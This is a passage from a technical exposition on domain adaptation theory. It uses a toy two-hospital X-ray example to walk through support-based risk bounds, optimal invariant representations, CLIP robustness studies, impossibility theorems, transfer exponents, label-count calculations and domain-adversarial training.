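No term in the formula can be negative, so an encoder with no pooled deficit has no deficit in any of the domains and a stable label relation across them. If one domain makes up a share w of the pool, its deficit is at most the pooled deficit divided by w. For each hospital, the limit is 0.382 / 0.5 = 0.764 bits. This limit is always finite, unlike the ratio bound between two separate domains, but it requires labels from every domain in the pool.

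### A bound with separate terms for lost information and missing support

The classic bounds add the whole distance between domains, even when the source data cover the target well. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* replaces that distance with a term for poorly covered values only. For a loss that never exceeds L and a chosen threshold ε,

R_T(f∘φ) ≤ E_S[w(Z) · ℓ(f(Z), Y)] + L · d_supp + η

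- w(z) is P_T(z)/P_S(z) if P_S(z) is at least ε, and 1 otherwise. The first term is therefore a reweighted source risk.
- d_supp adds up P_T(z) − P_S(z) over the values that are rarer than ε in the source and more common in the target.
- η is the difference in the head's loss between the target labels and the source labels, at target frequencies.

The proof uses the same hybrid as the exact split, with target frequencies and source labels. By definition, the target risk is the hybrid's risk plus η. Under log loss, η is the sum of the KL and entropy-change terms. To bound the hybrid's risk, the proof uses reweighting for well-covered values. Where a poorly covered value becomes more frequent, it assumes the worst possible loss on the added inputs.

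Here is the bound on the error rate for the two encoders, with the ordinary source head:

| Encoder and threshold | Reweighted source error | Missing support | η | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, ε = 0.05 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Fine, ε = 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fine, ε = 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The joint-error bound was 0.88 for the coarse encoder and 0.50 for the fine one, but it still needs a sensible threshold. At ε = 0.10, the 8% of source X-rays showing b2 no longer count as adequate coverage, and the bound assumes the head is wrong on all the additional X-rays. Lowering the threshold avoids that assumption but allows larger weights. Each source example of b2 then counts more than five times, which makes the estimate noisy if there are few of them. For continuous representations, the threshold applies to a density,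 so it also depends on the units of Z.

If 10% of the second hospital's X-rays showed a device that never appeared in the first hospital's X-rays, the bound on the error rate would rise by 0.10 whatever the head predicted for them. That seems right, since the source data provide no evidence about whether those predictions are correct. The bound doesn't apply to log loss, which has no largest value.

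The remaining difficulty is η, which is zero for an invertible encoder but can't be measured for any other encoder without target labels. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath conjecture that η grows as the encoder becomes less invertible, at least when the labelling rule is smooth. They suggest adding a reconstruction loss, which trains the encoder to keep enough information to rebuild its input. This helps only if rebuilding the input depends on the details that matter for the label. If b1 and b2 differ in a few faint pixels, an encoder can merge them and still rebuild the X-ray almost perfectly. An invertible encoder would keep them distinct, but it can't improve the overlap between the domains.

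They also ran an experiment showing how misleading a good refit can be. The source was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the target was the same collection with more and more digits removed, so the source always covered the target. They trained encoders to make the two domains indistinguishable. As they removed digits, the source head's error on the target rose steadily, yet a head refitted on target labels, with the encoder frozen, did nearly as well as a network trained on the target from the start.

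The encoder had clearly kept the information the target needed. A plausible explanation is that it lost information in the source. If it maps some 0s and 5s to the same place and the target has no 0s, a refitted head learns to label that place 5, while the source head has learned a mixture of 0 and 5. Checking only the target deficit would have missed this merge. The theorem on stable relations explains why the source deficit matters too.

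### Which representations are optimal under input shift

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, ask what conditions an encoder must meet for source training to be completely safe. They assume unlimited source data and consider every head that minimizes source risk. They score an encoder by the target risk of the worst of these heads, averaged over all pairs of source and target domains.

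There are two main assumptions. The first is that the best prediction for an input is the same in every domain where that input occurs. For log loss, this means that only the distribution of inputs can differ between domains. The second is that every best prediction that occurs in one domain occurs in all of them. For error rate, this means that each label is the best guess for some input in every domain, for example in every hospital. For log loss, the second assumption is much stronger, because the same set of label probabilities must occur in every domain.

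Under these assumptions, an encoder is optimal if and only if

- one head on its output can predict as well as the best predictor on the raw inputs, over all domains together;
- every representation value that occurs in one domain occurs in all of them.

For log loss, the first condition is the same as a pooled deficit of zero. The conditions are sufficient because a head that is best in the source makes the right prediction at every value that occurs there, and with matching supports no other values occur in the target.

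The conditions are also necessary. If the encoder discards label information, no head can match the best predictor on the raw inputs. If a representation value occurs only in the target domain, some of the best source heads predict badly there, and optimality is defined by the worst of these heads. To show that an optimal encoder exists, Ruan and colleagues construct one that outputs the best prediction for each input.

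The fine encoder meets both conditions, even though its output distributions in the two hospitals are 0.40 apart. The coarse encoder and a constant encoder both have matching supports but fail the first condition. In this setting, then, the output values don't need to occur equally often in both hospitals, and having the same values occur in both is not enough to meet the conditions.

### Without any knowledge of the target

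An encoder chosen from source data alone can't meet these conditions except by luck. Ruan and colleagues prove something stronger: if such an encoder beats a constant encoder on one target made of unseen inputs, there are infinitely many other targets on which it does worse. Their proof for the error rate works like this:

1. The best head on a constant encoder always predicts the most common source label. In the toy case this is disease, at 88%.
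2. An encoder can beat it on unseen inputs only if its head sometimes predicts "no disease". Let d be an unseen kind of X-ray for which it does so.
3. Construct a target in which 90% of X-rays are d, all with disease, and the other 10% follow the source distribution.
4. The head on the learned encoder is wrong on every d, so its error is at least 0.90. The constant encoder's error is 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012.

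The constructed target is allowed because the source data do not constrain the label of d. Any share of d above one half also works, so there are infinitely many such targets. A related result shows that if an encoder maps an unseen input to a value the source never produced, there is a target on which the worst of the heads that perform best on the source has an error arbitrarily close to 1.

The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every possible target domain, but it doesn't estimate how often a bad target would occur. Real hospitals don't select their X-rays to defeat an encoder, so learned encoders may still be useful. However, a claim that an encoder is robust to new domains has to rest on some knowledge of those domains, such as unlabelled examples, labels or a believable assumption.

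Ruan and colleagues tested how including the target style in encoder training affects predictions on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained encoders with a penalty that encourages matching supports, then deliberately picked bad source heads, as the definition requires. The average log likelihood in the target was −0.8 when encoder training included all four styles and −4.2 when it excluded the target style (values nearer zero are better).

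### Contrastively pre-trained encoders

Because training on labelled data from every domain is rarely possible, Ruan and colleagues proposed using captions. A photograph and a sketch of a dog often have similar captions, so an encoder that keeps only what the caption describes would keep the label and drop the style. They prove that this gives an optimal encoder if the captions preserve the label information, the same range of captions occurs in every domain, and the supports match.

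OpenAI trained its encoder CLIP in nearly this way, on 400 million images with captions. The training was *contrastive*, meaning that it pulls the representation of an image towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. Ruan and colleagues tested CLIP on DomainBed, a benchmark in which a model is trained on several domains and tested on another. The table gives the accuracy in percent on the held-out domain for four DomainBed datasets, including TerraIncognita, which contains camera-trap pictures of animals.

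| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on source domains | 86.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 |
| Frozen CLIP with a linear head | 93.7 | 79.6 | 36.9 | 52.8 |
| Frozen CLIP, small added network with support penalty | 94.9 | 80.0 | 40.6 | 53.7 |
| Same, with labelled target images in training | 97.2 | 86.3 | 76.5 | 66.7 |

CLIP was far better than ordinary training on three collections and far worse on camera traps, which Ruan and colleagues attribute to a lack of such pictures in its training data. The last row suggests that CLIP's representation still held much of the information the task needed, but that training on the source domains did not teach the classifier how to use it. In that row CLIP was still frozen, and a small network on top of it reached 76.5% on camera traps when trained with labelled target images.

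Two details weaken the comparison. Ruan and colleagues used target accuracy to choose the settings of their added network, and the ordinary networks were smaller than this version of CLIP. A CLIP model with the same architecture as the ordinary networks still outperformed them on the same three collections, but by a smaller margin.

The penalty's benefit is modest. In another test, they adjusted CLIP on a public set of web images and captions, then measured accuracy on seven shifted versions of a standard image task. Average accuracy was 52.6% for the original CLIP, 50.0% after adjustment without the penalty, and 51.3% after adjustment with a penalty that removes unneeded information. They suspect that the adjusted versions scored below the original because the data was of lower quality and they adjusted only a small network on top of CLIP.

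The evidence for captions also doesn't separate their effect from that of the training images. DINO, an encoder trained without captions, did worse than ordinary training in the benchmark, and Ruan and colleagues took this as support for their theory. But DINO had also learned from a different and much smaller set of images. Fang and colleagues later found that CLIP's robustness came mostly from what was in its training data, and that language and the contrastive loss contributed little.

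Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, then tested whether CLIP had simply seen the target domains before. They built a classifier to separate natural photographs from *renditions* such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They used it to assemble a training set of 57 million photographs, trained CLIP models from scratch and tested them on cleaned test sets:

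| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

At least 8% of the web images were renditions, and including them more than doubled the accuracy on renditions. The relative loss from leaving them out was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. Photographs helped a little, because models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

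This result fits the theorem that some knowledge of the target domain is necessary, since CLIP had plenty of it. The result also weakens the idea that captions alone make an encoder robust to styles absent from its training data.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a CLIP model's representation of each DomainBed test image matched the text of its correct label before any further training. They removed images that were likely mislabelled or contained visible text, then split the rest by whether the match exceeded a threshold. CLIPood, a strong method for adapting CLIP, reached 84.7% accuracy on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the others. Some of that gap reflects harder images, because the accuracy of a model trained with labelled data from all domains also fell, from 91.0% to 75.8%. But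 CLIPood trailed that model by about 6 points on the well-matched images and about 19 on the others.

A combination of older methods scored 57.2% on poorly matched images, so newer methods had improved mainly on images that the pre-trained model already handled well. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly rely on pre-trained features and learn few new ones that transfer.

### Finding merged groups and checking their mix

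The second hospital can check which groups of inputs the encoder merged and whether their mix is different in the target domain. This requires some labelled source examples and information about which group each target X-ray belongs to. The group is often easier to find out than the diagnosis. For example, hospital records may list implants.

1. *List groups whose labels differ.* Radiologists can name shadows that resemble disease. Software can suggest others: Teterwak and colleagues used a language-model system to describe how two sets of images differ, and found that the poorly matched images often showed the labelled object as a small part of a larger scene.
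2. *Check whether the encoder merges them.* Fit one probe on Z and another on Z together with the group, and compare their log losses on held-out source examples. With ideal probes, the gap is a lower limit on the deficit, because the group is part of what the input reveals. For implants and the coarse encoder, it is the whole 0.194 bits.
3. *Compare the mixes.* Among X-rays with similar representations, count the share from each group in both hospitals. At B, the share of implants is 40% in the source and 70% in the target.
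4. *Correct the head if the mix has changed.* Average the source label probabilities within each group using the target shares. At B this gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, the true target value, without a single target diagnosis.

The corrected head reduces the error from 0.44 to 0.20, the best possible with the coarse encoder. If the hospital also gives the head each new patient's group, that information undoes the merge and the error falls to 0.02.

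When nobody can identify the groups, a weaker check is possible with unlabelled data. It compares a domain classifier trained on the raw X-rays with one trained on the representations to estimate the difference in information about the domain, I(X; domain) − I(Z; domain). This difference measures how much the hospitals differ among inputs that share a representation value. Under a pure input shift, it is an upper limit on I(Y; domain | Z), the pooled formula's term for an unstable label relation.

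For the coarse encoder the difference is 0.145 − 0.125 = 0.020 bits, equal to that term. With real images it would probably be much larger, because the encoder rightly discards differences between scanners that have nothing to do with disease. Estimating the difference from two imperfect classifiers adds the same error as comparing any two probes. A difference close to zero is reassuring, but a large one doesn't show whether the encoder discarded something irrelevant, such as a serial number, or something the new domain needs, such as evidence of an implant.

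All these checks assume that the labels within each group stay the same. If some of the second hospital's b1 shadows came from healed infections, the counts would be the same and the corrected head would still be wrong.

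## Knowing when labels from the new domain are required

If healed infections caused some of the b1 shadows at the second hospital, no number of unlabelled X-rays would reveal it. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* reduced this problem to two projections of a square, and Wu and colleagues applied their exact split to the same example.

### Two encoders that only a target label can separate

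Each input has a horizontal coordinate x₁ and a vertical coordinate x₂, both between −1 and 1. Source inputs lie in the top-left quadrant, labeled 1, and the bottom-right quadrant, labeled 0. Target inputs lie in the top-right quadrant, labeled 1, and the bottom-left quadrant, labeled 0. All points in the occupied quadrants are equally likely. The horizontal encoder outputs x₁ and the vertical encoder outputs x₂.

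Each encoder has a head that classifies the source perfectly. On the vertical encoder, the head predicts 1 when x₂ is positive, and on the horizontal encoder, it predicts 1 when x₁ is negative. (Wu and colleagues formally allow only heads that predict 1 above a threshold, which must be an oversight, because the horizontal encoder's head predicts 1 below one.) In the target, the vertical encoder's head is always right and the horizontal encoder's head is always wrong.

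| | Horizontal encoder | Vertical encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0 | 0 |
| Distance between source and target representations | 0 | 0 |
| Information deficit in each domain | 0 | 0 |
| Joint error | 1 | 0 |
| Target error of the source head | 1 | 0 |

The distance is zero because each coordinate is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both domains. Without target labels, one can compute only the source error, the distance and the source deficit, and all three are the same for both encoders.

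More unlabelled data would not help. A flipped target could have the same inputs but the opposite labels, with label 0 in the top-right quadrant and label 1 in the bottom-left. The horizontal head would then always be right and the vertical head always wrong. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data have the same distribution in both cases, so any method will behave the same way in both. If it predicts 1 for some top-right input with probability p, its chance of error there is 1 − p in the original target and p in the flipped one. The two chances add up to 1 at every target input, so the method's error is at least one half in one of the two targets. This holds for every predictor, including those that use both coordinates.

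Assuming that only the input distribution changes doesn't help either. The source and target have no inputs in common, so for either version of the target, one labelling rule on the whole square can match both the source and target labels.

Unlabelled data does give a warning, because a domain classifier on the raw inputs would separate the domains perfectly, but this warning is the same for both encoders.

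If one of the two heads is known to be right, a single target label is enough to choose between them, because they disagree on every target input. For example, if a top-right input has label 1, the vertical head is right. With that label, someone could also keep the horizontal encoder and reverse its head, which would then make no errors in the target.

### Assumptions that fail to replace target labels

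*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) extended this kind of argument to three common assumptions: the labelling rule is the same in both domains, the class-restricted distance is small, and the joint error is small. A set of assumptions *suffices* if some method works for every pair of domains that satisfies them. The method works if, given enough labelled source data and unlabelled target data, it gets as close as desired to the best target error in the class H, with probability as near 1 as desired.

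| Assumptions | Do they suffice? |
|---|---|
| Same labelling rule, small distance | No |
| Same labelling rule, small joint error | No |
| Small distance, small joint error | Yes |

Numbering the inputs from 0 to 1,999 shows why the top row fails. The source contains the odd numbers, all with label 0, and the target contains the even numbers. Heads predict 1 below some threshold, so two heads disagree on an unbroken run of numbers. Any such run contains almost equally many odd and even numbers, so the distance is only 0.001. But the even numbers could all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the data give no evidence for one over the other, so any method has an error of at least one half in one of the two cases.

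The general theorem applies to any class H with a finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. For every method and sample size, there is a labelling rule for which the target error is at least one half with probability at least one half.

For the middle row, suppose the lowest 85% of source inputs have label 1, the next 10% have label 0 and the top 5% have label 1. All the target inputs are in the top range, again at even positions, while the source inputs are only at odd positions. The target labels may be all 1 or all 0.

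| Head | Source error | Target error if the labels are 1 | Target error if the labels are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 1 for the lowest 85% only | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicts 1 everywhere | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

Whichever labels the target has, one of these heads does well in both domains, so the joint error is at most 0.10. The source data aren't enough to tell which head that is. Ordinary training picks the head in the top row. Reweighting the source to resemble the target puts nearly all the weight on the top 5%, so it picks the other head. Depending on the target labels, reweighting therefore either removes all the target error or raises it from 0 to 1, and the rest of the data are the same in both cases.

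The classic bound shows that a small distance between the domains and a small joint error are enough, without the assumption of a shared labelling rule. The hospital's guarantee therefore doesn't depend on this assumption, although it is the most popular one, but it does depend on the joint error, which can't be measured without target labels.

No disease depends on whether a number is odd or even, but the same problem can arise with realistic data. Ben-David and colleagues point out that there are usually so many possible inputs that the same one hardly ever appears in both samples. A shared labelling rule then doesn't constrain the data unless it also links the labels of similar inputs. The theorems don't apply once some target labels are available, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the situation could then be drastically different.

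### How large the samples must be

Stronger assumptions can make adaptation possible in principle but still require impractically large amounts of data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) kept the shared labelling rule and added two favourable conditions: every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target, and the learner knows a very simple class (VC dimension 1) that contains a perfect target predictor.

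Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact result. If s is the number of source examples, t the number of unlabelled target inputs and |X| the number of possible inputs, then for some such class no method can reach an error of ε with probability 1 − δ when

s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

For black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, with ε and δ both 0.05, the right-hand side is about 3 × 10³⁸.

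A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Let the source cover all inputs evenly, half of them with label 1 and half with label 0, and let the target cover only one of these halves. The class contains two heads, "always disease" and "never disease", and one of them makes no errors on the target. A single target label shows which head is correct. Unlabelled target data help only if an input in the target sample also appears in the source sample, and finding such a match takes samples of roughly √|X| inputs.

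Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which most of the large sample can be unlabelled target data, with an ordinary number of source labels. Unlabelled target data can therefore be useful, but a hospital may not be able to collect enough.

The problem largely disappears if the known class contains a perfect source predictor. Under a pure input shift, any predictor's target error is at most ρ times its source error, where ρ is the frequency ratio that limited the growth of the deficit. A source error near zero therefore guarantees a target error near zero without any target data. Label noise weakens this guarantee. For the fine encoder's head in the toy case, the bound is 5.25 × 0.04 = 0.21, ten times the true target error.

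Another way to avoid needing target labels is to assume that labels rarely change between nearby inputs. Ben-David reports a guarantee for giving each target input the label of its nearest source example, but one of the error terms shrinks only as (1/m)^(1/(d+1)) with m source examples in d dimensions. Halving it with d = 10 takes 2,048 times as many examples. An encoder with few output dimensions would help if nearby representation values also had similar labels across domains, but this is usually uncertain.

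### Assumptions that tie target error to source error

The impossibility results rest on heads that do well in the source and badly in the target. A more direct assumption limits how far this can go. The *excess risk* of a head, written E_S(h) or E_T(h), is its error in a domain minus the lowest error that any head in H reaches there. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure the relation between the two with a *transfer exponent*, a number γ > 0 such that, for some constant C and every head h in H,

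C · E_S(h) ≥ E_T(h)^γ

Equivalently, the target excess risk is at most (C · E_S(h))^(1/γ). When γ is large, a head needs extremely low excess risk in the source before this bound guarantees decent performance in the target.

For example, suppose target inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, with label 1 above zero. Source inputs follow the same labelling rule but have density |x|, so they are rare near zero. A head that puts its threshold at t instead of zero has an error of t/2 in the target and t²/2 in the source, so γ is 2. An excess error of 0.02% in the source can correspond to 1% in the target. The classic bound is much looser, because it adds a distance of 0.25 however many source labels there are.

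When the same head is best in both domains, the lowest excess target risk that any method can guarantee is, up to constants, of the order

(n_S^(1/γ) + n_T)^(−1/(2−β))

with n_S source labels and n_T target labels, as *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) summarises the result. The number β runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for easier, less noisy problems. The term n_S^(1/γ) works as an effective sample size. Ten thousand source labels are worth about 10,000 target labels if γ is 1, about 100 if γ is 2, and about 10 if γ is 4. An exponent below 1 is also possible, for instance when the source has more examples near the decision boundary, and source labels are then worth more than target labels.

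The sum is at most twice its larger term, so a method that knew the exponent could ignore the smaller one and lose only a constant factor. Hanneke and Kpotufe also show that one can decide near-optimally how much data to buy from each domain without knowing the exponent.

In the toy case, the fine encoder has an exponent of 1 with C = 5.25. The coarse encoder has no finite exponent, because its best source head has zero excess risk in the source and 0.24 in the target. The exponent also depends on which heads H contains. In the square, H has a finite exponent if it contains only the vertical heads, but not if it also contains the horizontal heads. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) studies the choice between classes of heads and constructs problems in which the class with the better exponent in one has the worse exponent in another.

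### A risk-transfer lemma that allows some labels to change

An exponent rules out a case like B. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) allows such cases but penalizes them. It studies language models that answer a query after retrieving similar labelled examples from a database. The database is the source, the queries are the target, and the model stays frozen.

Their lemma also applies to a representation. Let p_S(z) and p_T(z) be the probabilities that Y = 1 at z. The *relative signal strength* at z is (p_S(z) − ½)/(p_T(z) − ½), or zero if this is negative or z never occurs in the source. It is zero when the two domains favour opposite labels, and small when the source labels are much closer to even than the target labels. Choose a threshold κ, and let u be the share of target inputs whose signal strength is below κ. If no value that occurs in the target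 is more than ρ times as common in one domain as in the other, then for every head

target excess risk ≤ u + (ρ/κ) × source excess risk

Excess risk here means the error above the lowest that any head at all could reach. The proof treats the two groups of inputs separately:

1. Where the signal strength is below κ, assume the worst. The excess risk at each input is at most 1, so these inputs add at most u.
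2. Elsewhere, both domains favour the same label, so a head that picks the worse label does so in both. The cost of picking it is 2|p(z) − ½|, which is at most 1/κ times as high in the target as in the source.
3. Changing from source to target frequencies multiplies this cost by at most ρ.

With the coarse encoder, the hospitals agree at A and favour opposite labels at B, so u is 0.60. The source head has zero excess risk on the source, and the lemma bounds its excess risk on the target by 0.60, but the true value is 0.24. The bound is loose mainly because the target labels at B are split 30/70, so picking the wrong label there adds 0.4 to the excess risk instead of 1. Multiplying u by 0.4 gives the true value, 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.24.

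Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method with access only to the source can guarantee an excess risk below u/2, where u is the share of target inputs for which either label could be the better one without any change to the source data. The argument resembles the one for the square.

In a sentiment task, each of 878 people who had rated sentences was treated as a separate target domain. Raters disagreed on about 40% of labels. A language model, Qwen3.5-4B, saw either random examples rated by the target person or similar sentences retrieved from a database. Retrieval did much better than random examples when the database held only that person's ratings, and it was still ahead for up to 16 examples when 100 other raters were added. As the share of other raters' labels grew, retrieval became steadily worse, and random examples from the target person eventually did better. The problem remained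 with the larger Qwen3.5-27B. This is good evidence that a stronger model can't make up for labels that follow a different rule, although the raters' opinions differ more openly than doctors' diagnoses usually would.

### How uncertain the target labels remain

Worst-case theorems can exaggerate the need for labels, because the labelling rule that makes adaptation fail may be very improbable. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) instead average over combinations of source inputs, target inputs and labelling rule, and assume the learner knows in advance how probable each combination is. The labelling rule is the same in both domains and gives every input exactly one label.

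After seeing the data, the learner discards the rules that contradict the source labels and updates the probabilities of the others. Dong and colleagues prove that the optimal learner gives each target input the label with the highest total probability among the remaining rules. Its expected error, e*, is one minus that probability, averaged over target inputs.

They measure hardness by the *posterior target label uncertainty*, U, which is the entropy of the label under the remaining rules, averaged over target inputs. With two labels, they prove that every learner has an expected error of at least

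U²/4 + (e*)²

With K > 2 labels, the lower limit is (U − 1)/log₂(K − 1). The two-label limit is an odd practical tool because it depends on e*, which is itself a better limit. Dropping (e*)² leaves U²/4, which requires only the uncertainty U. The earlier bound on error from entropy shows that e* is at most U/2.

In the square, suppose the original and flipped targets are equally probable. The uncertainty U is then 1 bit for every target input, and e* and the lower limit are both 0.5. If the learner has good reason to give the original target a probability of 0.9, U falls to 0.47 bits and e* to 0.10. One target label reduces U and e* to zero.

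Dong and colleagues give cases in which other measures fail. In one, the label depends on an unknown threshold between −1 and 1, and the target inputs are spread evenly over that interval. If the source inputs lie only outside the interval, the optimal learner's error averages 0.25. If they also cover the parts of the interval below −0.5 and above 0.5, it averages about 0.06. The transfer exponent is infinite in both cases, but the uncertainty for the hardest threshold falls from 0.72 to 0.36 bits.

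In another case, the learner needs only unlabelled data from the target. It knows that the boundary between the labels passes through a fixed point and the centre of the target inputs. It can find the centre from unlabelled target inputs and use one source label to tell which side has which label, so the optimal error is zero. Yet the class-restricted distance is 1, its maximum, and the transfer exponent is infinite.

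This approach needs a list of possible labelling rules with their probabilities, which nobody has for a real hospital. Dong and colleagues replace the target distribution with a sample of target inputs, which is easy to collect, but their method still needs the rules' probabilities. A rough substitute is to train several predictors that fit the source equally well and measure how often they disagree on target X-rays. Frequent disagreement is a good reason to collect target labels, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are unnecessary, because ten networks that all learned the horizontal coordinate would agree and all be wrong.

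### Counting the labels needed to choose among candidates

Suppose the hospital has k candidates, each an encoder with a head, all fixed before anyone sees the target labels. It labels n random target X-rays and picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on them. Let η be the extra error the hospital will accept over the best candidate, and δ the chance it will accept of exceeding η.

1. The choice can go wrong only if the best candidate's measured error is at least η/2 too high, or if a candidate more than η worse than the best has a measured error at least η/2 too low.
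2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, puts the chance of each of these accidents at no more than exp(−nη²/2).
3. At most k such accidents are possible, so the total chance is at most k · exp(−nη²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

n = (2/η²) · ln(k/δ)

The table gives the number of labels for δ = 0.05.

| Candidates | Within 0.10 of the best | Within 0.05 of the best |
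|---|---|---|
| 2 | 738 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 1,060 | 4,239 |
| 100 | 1,521 | 6,081 |

The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of k, but halving η quadruples it. If one candidate is known to be perfect, the hospital can reject any candidate after a single mistake. A candidate with an error above η makes no mistakes on n labeled examples with probability at most (1 − η)ⁿ, so (1/η) · ln(k/δ) labels are enough. For ten candidates and η = 0.05, that is 106 labels instead of 4,239.

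Labelling only the X-rays on which the candidates disagree saves even more, and finding those takes no labels. With two possible labels and two candidates, exactly one is right on each disagreement. If they disagree on a share d of target X-rays and their errors differ by η, the better one is right on a fraction ½ + η/(2d) of the disagreements. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

n = (2d²/η²) · ln(1/δ)

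If the candidates disagree on 10% of X-rays and their errors differ by 0.05, the formula gives 24 labels. For the coarse encoder, the new head predicts disease only at A. It disagrees with the old head at B and is right on 70% of those cases. The formula gives 38 labels here, and an exact binomial calculation gives 17. In the square, the candidates disagree everywhere and one is always right, so one label is enough.

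If there are more candidates and one is perfect, a well-chosen X-ray might rule out half of those remaining, so four labels could be enough for ten candidates. If each X-ray separates only one candidate from the others, finding the perfect one could take nine labels. Labels chosen to separate candidates are good for comparing them, but measuring the winner's error takes a random sample.

The hospital could instead add its target labels to the source data and train on everything. For this case, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations and Risks for Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that weights the source and target errors by each domain's share of the labels. With 10,000 source labels and 100 target labels, the target error gets about 1% of the weight. The rest goes to the source error, the distance and the difference in labels between the domains.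 A hundred target labels therefore barely change this bound, but they could easily be enough to choose between two candidates that often disagree.

The chosen model can't do better than the best candidate. Every head on the coarse encoder has a target error of at least 0.20, so the candidates should include other encoders as well as other heads.

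## Training an encoder so that two domains look alike

The hospital can also train a new encoder on its own unlabelled X-rays and the first hospital's labelled ones. The usual approach is to reduce the two terms of the classic bound that can be estimated without target labels, the source error and the distance between the domains. If the distance reaches zero, the encoder's output is an *invariant representation*, meaning that it has the same distribution in both domains.

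### Two networks trained against each other

The best-known version of this plan is *domain-adversarial training*, from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It adds a third part to the encoder φ and the head f. This is a domain classifier c, which takes a representation and outputs the probability that it came from the source. The objective is

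E = L_S(f∘φ) − λ · [D_S(c∘φ) + D_T(c∘φ)]

L_S is the head's log loss on labelled source examples. D_S and D_T are the domain classifier's average log losses on source and target inputs, and the weight λ sets how much they count. Each training step works like this:

1. Run a batch through the encoder, half of it labelled source examples and half unlabelled target inputs.
2. Adjust the head to lower its loss on the source half.
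3. Adjust the domain classifier to lower its loss on the whole batch.
4. Adjust the encoder to lower the head's loss and raise the domain classifier's loss.

A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the domain classifier lets ordinary training software do all this in one pass. The layer leaves the representation unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. Ganin and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1 during training because the domain classifier's signal is noisy at the start. The value reached 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and 0.99 at the halfway point. After training, the domain classifier is no longer needed, and the source head makes the predictions in the target domain.

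### Which part of the risk it reduces

For a fixed encoder and equal numbers of source and target inputs, the best domain classifier has an average log loss of 1 − JS bits. JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the average KL divergence of the two distributions of Z from their midpoint. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no values in common. It also equals the information that Z gives about the domain, which Oda's method measured earlier. With the best domain classifier in place, then, the encoder minimises

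source log loss + 2λ · JS

(leaving out a constant). There are five ways to group the toy inputs a, b1 and b2, so the encoder that optimizes this objective at each λ is easy to find.

| Inputs the encoder merges | Source log loss | JS | Selected when λ is | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine encoder) | 0.229 | 0.145 | below 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| a and b1 | 0.237 | 0.119 | 0.16 to 1.17 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
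| a and b2 | 0.506 | 0.005 | 1.17 to 2.31 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| b1 and b2 (coarse encoder) | 0.423 | 0.125 | never | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| All three (constant encoder) | 0.529 | 0 | above 2.31 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

At λ = 1, the objective merges a with b1, which is harmless because both nearly always mean disease. At λ = 1.2, it merges a with b2, and the target error rises from 0.02 to 0.44. The hospital would notice this failure even without target labels because the source error triples. The interval example below has no such warning sign.

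When the representation is invariant, the input-shift term in the exact decomposition of the target risk is zero. The KL term and the entropy-change term depend on the distribution of labels given Z, but the training objective doesn't use target labels. Wu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training addresses only the input-shift term. They add that even this term may not be worth reducing. With the right encoder, the two domains may still contain the same things in different proportions, and training would then distort a good representation to remove a harmless difference.

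The objective also doesn't quite match the bound that motivates it. Shui, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond H-Divergence* that the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence and the class-restricted distance can be far apart. In the previous section's example, where the source is odd numbers and the target is even numbers, the class-restricted distance for threshold heads is 0.001, but the JS divergence is 1 bit. A strong domain classifier would therefore push the encoder to change a representation that is already well aligned according to the bound. In practice the domain classifier is a small network, so it usually underestimates the JS divergence.

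### How much it helped on product reviews

Ganin and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews of four kinds of product, with 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews for each of the 12 source-target pairs. They started from either word counts or features from a denoising autoencoder, which was trained on unlabelled reviews from both domains to reconstruct reviews from corrupted copies. The table gives the target accuracy averaged over the pairs.

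| Features | Ordinary network | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.761 | 0.763 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.803 | 0.813 |

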